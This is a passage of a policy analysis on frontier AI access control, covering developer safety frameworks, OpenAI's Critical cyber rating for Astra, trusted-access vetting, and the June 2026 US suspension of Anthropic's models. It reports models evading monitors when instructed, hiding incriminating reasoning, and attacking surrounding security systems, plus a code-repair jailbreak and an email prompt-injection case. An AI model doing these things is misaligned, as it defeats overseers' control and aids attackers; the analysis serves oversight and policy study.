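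In Constantin's report, Binance does not explain what the AI tool was permitted to do or how the attackers misused it. If the tool could act on other engineers' computers at the request of the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled, it was a confused deputy. If it instead gave the attackers information that helped them break in by other means, tighter limits on what it could read would have mattered more than limits on what it could do.

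In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, a security executive, argues that the attack's only new element was its use of the victim's own AI tool. Segal lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the conventional steps. The AI tool was therefore one of several weak points, and removing it might only have slowed the attackers. A developer's checks on users would probably not have stopped them either, because they were working through a real employee's computer.

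### The developer, the business and the user

Responsibility in practice follows from what each party can control. The hidden instruction in the tester's email is a useful test:

| | What they control | When they would be at fault for the leaked report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | How well the model resists injected instructions, and what customers learn about its failures | It knew that this attack often worked and did not warn customers |
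| Business deploying the agent | Tools, credentials, approval rules, logs and revocation | It gave an assistant that only summarises mail permission to send it |
| User | The task, the accounts to connect and the actions to approve | The tester approved an email to a stranger without looking at the attachment |

The business deploying the model has the most control over how much damage it can do. The developer doesn't know which folder holds a customer's secrets, and most users can't check what an access token allows or tell whether an approval screen shows the real recipient. The developer takes on more of the responsibility when it also supplies the finished product. If Anthropic or OpenAI sells an email assistant, for example, it chooses the default permissions, and most customers will presumably keep them.

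One organisation can hold all three roles. In the Medicare case, OpenAI built the model, ran the agent and set the task, so no separate business or user could have imposed tighter limits. In the UK institute's test, Anthropic supplied the model, but the institute chose to connect it to the internet.

Users can fairly bear responsibility only for choices they understand and mistakes they can safely report. Segal advises people never to run unvetted code on a work computer and to use a virtual machine instead, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. He points out that an employee who has run malware during a job interview has a reason to hide it, because reporting it means admitting to the job search. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

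## How developers' safety frameworks divide the work

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will have in place before they release a model with those abilities. These safeguards can include classifiers, access tiers and sandboxes. The frameworks are fairly specific about when a model needs safeguards, but much vaguer about who may use it with some of them removed.

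### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

In October 2024 Anthropic described the safeguards it planned for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction. The plan had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Ordinary users would get the standard safeguards. If a partner needed looser ones, Anthropic would first review how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its work was. Anthropic called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning it would make up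 for the protection lost when the other safeguards were relaxed.

That plan was non-binding, but version 2 of the policy contained a similar requirement. Before sharing a model with reduced safeguards, Anthropic had to set criteria for trusted users and show that other controls, such as vetting and log retention, gave equivalent assurance. The standard was sensible, but Anthropic both wrote the criteria and judged whether they were good enough.

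Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, saying it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. An April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has a section on external review but none on trusted users. The Cyber Verification Program's help page lists the detailed entry rules.

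### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the Safeguards Report, which contains the evidence about a model's safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The framework lets OpenAI argue in three ways that malicious users will not cause severe harm: they cannot get past the model's refusals, monitoring will catch them in time, or the people with access will not use the model to cause such harm. The framework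 calls the third argument "trust-based access".

Access control therefore counts as proof under the framework, but the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also criticizes OpenAI for not having worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, a gap that became a practical problem in August 2026.

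### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a model reaches one, the company has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body has to approve it before general release. The framework lists user verification as a possible safeguard but gives no criteria for passing it. The paper by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describes a permission check in much more detail.

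Meta's February 2025 framework limits access to a model that reaches its "high" risk level to a core research team until Meta has reduced the risk. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, lists phased release to trusted users as one option.

xAI's August 2025 framework has an unusually concrete target: its deployed models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. It also allows xAI to keep some functions for trusted parties, but sets no comparable number for mistakes in choosing them.

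| Framework | What triggers safeguards | Model-level safety | Access control | Proof of adequacy | Who may get reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Thresholds that include chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research | Classifiers and jailbreak response, in the 2024 plan | Tiers and vetting, in the 2024 plan | Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Trustworthy partners with a beneficial use, in the 2024 plan; detailed rules are in the access programmes |
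| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | High before release, Critical during development as well | Refusals that resist jailbreaks | Trust-based access | Safeguards Report, reviewed internally | People who will not cause severe harm, with no pass mark |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Critical Capability Levels | Safety training, jailbreak detection | Account moderation and user verification, as options | Safety case, approved internally | No criteria |
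| Meta (2025) | High or critical risk | Measures that bring the risk down to moderate | Restriction to a small internal team | Internal assessment | No criteria |
| Microsoft (2025) | High or critical capability | Refusals | Phased release to trusted users | Internal assessment | "Trusted users", with no entry test |
| xAI (2025) | Benchmarks for dangerous requests | Under one in 20 restricted requests answered | Some functions for trusted parties only | Benchmark results | "Trusted parties", with no entry test |

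### The first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

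Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It produced a file that took over the computer when opened in the browser, and a chain of exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

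OpenAI ran the benchmarks with Daybreak Blue access, so the scores do not reflect what a member of the public would get. This was the right way to test for a dangerous ability, because a developer needs to know what the model could do for someone with fewer restrictions.

The rating required protection against malicious users and against the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Vetting users does not protect against the second danger, so most of the safeguards during development concerned the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), they included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything Astra did and wrote in its reasoning. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

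OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, though it says the reason was the Hugging Face break-in. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August, after new security requirements were in place.

For the release, OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals and gave its misuse monitors more context from earlier conversations. Another monitor tracks the model's use of tools and can stop an action that looks unauthorised. However, when testers instructed Astra to evade such monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it wrote less incriminating reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

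OpenAI set different limits for different users. It restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. This is the reverse of a trusted access programme, because OpenAI uses what it knows about an account to make the model stricter. The two September posts do not explain how OpenAI decides that an account is high-risk, or whether the account's owner can appeal.

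Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it eventually wanted. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it relaxed the safeguards only under Red. OpenAI wrote its framework before Daybreak existed, so the framework couldn't have specified which tier was strict enough for a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

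### The UK institute's test

The rating rested on OpenAI's own judgement alone until 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published some outside evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models attacked a simulated company network. The institute had reviewed the network's security design and had planted no way in, so the models had to find one. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

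In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This is strong evidence that it succeeds reliably, although a model with a true success rate of 80% would do as well about 7% of the time.

The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating. The result is mostly relevant to the second condition, an attack carried out from start to finish on a hardened target. But nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real bank's security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

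The institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so its result shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, but not whether they can prevent it. The institute also did not test whether Daybreak would admit someone who wanted to attack a real company.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in four areas. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on every criterion.

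Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have produced much better frameworks using only practices already in use in the industry.

Stelling and colleagues place deployment measures under risk treatment, along with security against theft and evidence that safeguards work. The median score in this area was 21%, and the best available practice again scored 54%. The paper's examples of deployment measures are fine-tuning, input and output filters, and usage monitoring. They don't include user verification, which suggests that outside assessors have also thought of misuse mainly as a matter of model behaviour.

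The frameworks did particularly badly on independent oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Many frameworks used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders can hardly check whether a company has kept these promises.

These scores are for written policies, so a company would do well with an excellent policy it ignored and badly with a vague one, however careful its staff. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The scores are also a year old. Anthropic has since replaced the top-scoring policy, and two of its later changes, regular Risk Reports and the trust's power over external review, address the complaint about oversight. The Future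 of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on much more than their frameworks, so its grades can't simply update these scores.

OpenAI has itself argued for a higher standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's. The paper's guidelines concern training, so they would not help much in judging who should get Daybreak Red.

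### Error rates for classifiers and for vetting

The companies' own publications support the criticism that they test access decisions less than model behaviour. In its September posts on Astra, OpenAI reported the refusal rate in its jailbreak tests and how often two models tried to attack the surrounding security systems when a task was too hard (56% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, none for Astra). It also ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it described the people who would get advanced access first only as a small group of alpha testers.

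The most useful figure for a verification programme would be its false-acceptance rate, the share of malicious applicants who get in. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one:

| | Refusals and classifiers | Verification programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases let through | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest published design; 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra | No published rate |
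| Legitimate cases blocked | 0.05% of real traffic for the same Anthropic design | No published rate |
| Outside testing | Bug bounties, the UK institute, SecureBio | No published results |
| Time before a mistake shows | Often minutes | Possibly months, or never |

The last row explains some of the gap. A tester who jailbreaks a model can see from the answer that the safeguard failed, but a developer that approves a criminal may learn of it only after an attack, if at all. Malicious applicants are probably also rare. If 5,000 people applied and one in 1,000 was malicious, the developer would have only five cases to learn from and would not know which applicants they were.

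But a developer could test part of the process now by paying people to apply under false pretences, for example with an invented consultancy or a borrowed certificate. In the worked example earlier, verification stopped being worthwhile once it let in about 7.9% of malicious users. If the developer rejected 37 realistic false applications in a row, it could be 95% confident that it admits less than 7.9% of such applicants. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 rejections in a row. Both numbers are far smaller than the 198,000 attempts on the classifier. Some of the penetration testing firms that apply for access run this kind of deception for their clients.

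Such a test would not cover a qualified tester who passes every check honestly and later takes a bribe. To show how it handles such cases, a developer could publish how many approved accounts it has reviewed and how many approved users it has banned. The number of bans would mean little without the number of reviews, since a company may have banned no one only because it never reviewed any accounts.

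The criticism that access decisions are less specified than model behaviour is weaker. Anthropic lists the accreditations it accepts and the uses each tier permits, in more detail than most developers give about their classifiers' rules. OpenAI has a security reason to keep some of its checks secret. It also treats access as part of its safety evidence, with a separate heading for trust-based access in the October 2026 system card for GPT-Rosalind-6, its life-science model. Approved users still face monitoring and some refusals. These points are a good answer to the complaint that the companies grant access carelessly, but how often their access decisions are wrong still needs to be measured.

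### A proposal for tiers set by an outside body

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that company frameworks set out what a developer must do as models become more capable, and "little about who downstream may obtain that capability". They propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** would cover deliberately limited models for education. Anyone could use them anonymously or download the weights.
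- **AI for Exploration** would cover stronger models for research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as ability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** would be open only to vetted organisations and purposes, with full logging and no public weights.

An assessor would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. If these factors indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. A developer therefore could not get a frontier model into the bottom tier by declaring a low-risk use such as homework help.

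Developers could assign the tiers themselves, as they in effect do now, or regulators could set thresholds in law. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international standards organisation publishing the criteria. This would remove a conflict of interest, because today the company that earns money from approving an applicant also decides whether the applicant qualifies.

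The tiers are too coarse for dual-use requests. They sort whole systems, so a vaccine researcher and the bank's penetration tester would both need the top tier, and someone would still have to decide which of them may get exploits. They also make little allowance for a frontier model that the public uses behind strong classifiers, such as Claude Fable 5. Under a strict reading of the proposal, Fable's abilities would put it in the top tier, and millions of people who use such models to write code or letters would need an organisation to vouch for them. The proposal would work better if the body assigned tiers to specific capabilities in each deployment.

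It would also need developers abroad to cooperate. The top tier rules out public weights, but an American or British institute has no power to stop a Chinese company such as Moonshot from publishing its weights.

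## When governments decide who may use a model

A government cannot easily stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, but it can act quickly against a company on its own territory. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone.

### The June 2026 suspension

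Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the news reached the White House. Amazon notified Anthropic, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. Axios reports that at least five other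 companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an unspecified national security threat. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed government approval before it let any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, use either model. By about 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

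Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

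### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her finding that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to repair it. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws were. Moussouris considered such repairs ordinary defensive work and the kind of help defenders most need from AI. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do the same.

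The administration considered the bypass much more serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. Some outsiders also blamed Anthropic for the controls because it had publicly called Mythos too dangerous to release. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said that governments eventually believe companies that make such claims.

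Anthropic then tried Amazon's examples on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Every other model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. (Anthropic's first public statement, on 12 June, had described the flaws as minor and already known, but did not mention the exploit code.)

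This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic could not restrict. The evidence about the technique is weaker because the comparison covers only the flaws in the report, which Anthropic called relatively simple. On harder code, the same kind of request might have revealed flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, when it badly wanted its models back. However, it reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

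The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts. The few that succeed still get some information out of the model, though Anthropic considers it too vague to help an attacker. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. The block rate suggests she was wrong about the first point, but Anthropic concedes the second, since the classifier now stops more innocent requests.

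Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. Even a small increase could interrupt many legitimate users, because nearly everyone who asks a model to repair code is an ordinary programmer. Suppose one such request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier blocks an additional 1% of the harmless ones. It would then block about 100 more harmless requests for each attacker it stopped, and the attacker could take the same code to another model. Anthropic drafted its jailbreak severity scale after this dispute, partly to give governments an agreed standard for when to act.

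### A rule about people for a fault in a classifier

The bypass was a fault in a content safeguard, but the government responded with an access rule, which was poorly suited to the problem. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and Lutnick's letter would not have removed the American's access. It would have removed access for a British penetration tester working in Boston with a bank's consent. The partners using Mythos 5 also lost access, although they had no need to get past Fable 5's classifiers because Anthropic had given them a version with fewer safeguards.

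Anthropic also could not apply the rule selectively, because its accounts did not reliably record the nationality of the person behind each request. A passport check would not have been enough, because the rule exempted permanent residents of the United States, who hold foreign passports. Checking nationality is harder still for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, notes that requests also arrive through APIs, internal tools and autonomous agents. If an American bank's software sends a request, the API key identifies the bank, but the person who started the task may be an employee in Mumbai.

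A developer could perhaps build such a system in a few months, but Anthropic had only an afternoon. Restoring Mythos 5 on 26 June was much easier, because Anthropic could give access to a limited set of known organisations one at a time.

A response aimed at the classifier might have done less damage. Anthropic already sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so it could have sent all code-repair requests there while it trained the new classifier. This would have frustrated programmers for two weeks, but the rest of Fable 5's users would have kept access to it.

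The government may also have chosen an access rule because it was already unhappy about who had Mythos. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to The Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other outlets named the company as SK Telecom, which has said there is no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another report, from a single source, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says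 the government never raised the matter.

If this was the real worry, an access rule was the right kind of response, but the government could have used a much narrower one. A few weeks earlier, it had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic did so quickly. Withdrawing one organisation's access affects only that organisation, whereas the June letter affected hundreds of millions of people. Yet the letter did not name the older Mythos Preview, which Techzine reports some members of Project Glasswing went on using.

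### The legal basis

Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. The regulations let the Commerce Department tell one company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. These "is informed" letters take effect without public rule-making. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce sends them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

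Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions it cites. One concerns military-intelligence use by people or organizations from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable 5 enabled, or why a rule about those countries should apply to someone from Canada. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

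It is harder to say whether a foreigner who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule plainly applies to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights, but an ordinary user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

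The deemed export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It is therefore hard to see why every chat with a model should count as a controlled release just because users can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Commerce could still make that argument and quote Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese labs in support.

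Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more willing to grant the government some authority. He separates three things it might control. Export law applies most clearly to the weights, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly anyone else. Dangerous outputs might count as "technology" if they contain information necessary for building or using controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Control over all remote use is the most doubtful. Export law had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend it. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not block the dangerous outputs, and that depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

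The controls also face a free speech objection, since US courts have treated published code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

### Early access and approved partners

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity ten days before the letter. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to set up classified tests of hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it,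 and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under a separate clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

The order also asks the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such defenders are the least likely to have the staff and paperwork that the companies' own programmes require.

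Two White House offices next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, the first such request the US government had made before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* uses the milder phrase "shared with the government". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

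Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The left-leaning think tank often criticises the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, but it changed its plans on request two weeks after its main rival lost its best models, which is hard to call purely voluntary.

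The government had also begun to influence who could join the companies' access programmes. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in the spring the government opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing CNBC's two unnamed sources, that by July the government had to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

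Since October, the government has also helped Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access, the tier for authorised attacks on critical systems. A good argument for this is that intelligence agencies may know things about an applicant's owners that no registration document would show. The argument is weaker for the lower tiers, where a government review would delay thousands of ordinary security teams and could rarely add much to what an accreditation or work history already shows.

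The companies and officials have explained what Specialized Access is for, but the voluntary framework is still secret. The administration finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. People briefed on the framework told Axios, in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, that it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Leaving out open-weight models is odd, because developers can restrict a closed model at any time but an open one only before they publish it.

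### ENISA and European access

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had already been invited to join Project Glasswing when the June letter arrived, but then learned that access was no longer possible. Techzine infers that Anthropic was deciding organisation by organisation with the US restrictions in mind, but nobody has published the criteria. ENISA would presumably pass any test of identity, skill or purpose that Anthropic sets for security teams, but it is outside the United States.

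*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that such exclusions will push other countries to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones. The European Commission had just announced a package of measures for technological independence, and a group that includes the arms maker BAE Systems had announced plans for a British frontier model. These projects did not begin with the June letter. Most countries are a long way from matching Anthropic, so open-weight models are the quicker alternative, and many of the best are Chinese. If a US restriction moves a European defender from Claude to a downloaded Chinese model, Anthropic loses a customer and the US government gains no control over how anyone uses the replacement.

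European law offers ENISA little help because it cannot make the United States allow a model into Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

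The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closer to addressing who may use a model. Its safety chapter lists staged access among the safeguards a developer can choose. For example, the developer might open an API to vetted users first and widen access as evidence comes in, but the developer decides who those users are. RUSI's commentary notes that the Code also calls for "appropriate access" for the outside experts who test models, without defining the term.

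### China's draft controls and the MONITOR Act

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

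The Chinese draft therefore takes the opposite position on the question raised by the June letter. A Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre abroad, but not to answer a foreigner's prompts from a server in China. This rule is much easier to follow, since a company knows where its servers are and does not have to know each user's nationality. But it does little to prevent misuse, although the commerce ministry named that as one of its aims. A foreign criminal could use the model through its website unless the developer's own safeguards blocked the request.

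In the US Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is one of three major proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law. Requiring approval would give companies an answer before launch, when a refusal would not take the model away from existing customers. But deciding whether a model may be released is different from deciding who may use it. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards, so a regulator that judged Fable 5 safe for the public would still have to decide whether its approval covered Mythos 5 and whether Anthropic could keep choosing who gets Mythos 5.

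| Rule | What the government decides | Basis for the decision | Does it restrict use through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter, June 2026 | Whether any foreign national may use two named models | Private letter under export regulations | Yes, by nationality |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Which models to review early, and, with developers, which partners get them first | Classified tests and an unpublished framework | Only by agreement with the developer |
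| EU AI Act | Whether a model may stay on the EU market | Published law | It can, by restricting the model |
| China's draft controls | Whether a company may export listed technologies | Draft list, open about its exemptions | No |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Whether an advanced model may be released | A statute, if Congress passes it | It can, by withholding approval |

### Public rules and state gatekeeping

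A government has some advantages over a company in deciding who gets a dangerous capability. It has intelligence about foreign organisations, can compare models from several developers, and does not earn money from each approval. Even Anthropic wants the government to have some of this power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing two days before the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

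The main objection to the present arrangement is that outsiders cannot tell whether a decision is sound or motivated by a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the two were still in court in June. An official told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris, the outside reviewer, as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can reproduce an exploit. The security concern may have been entirely sincere, but the government has no good way to prove that if it publishes neither its tests nor its reasons.

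Secrecy also helps some companies more than others. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) points out that large developers have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. RUSI's commentary adds that without a common standard each developer has to negotiate alone, and a company that has just been punished is in no position to refuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a harsher case in which the government secretly treats one political party as a trusted partner before an election and turns the other away.

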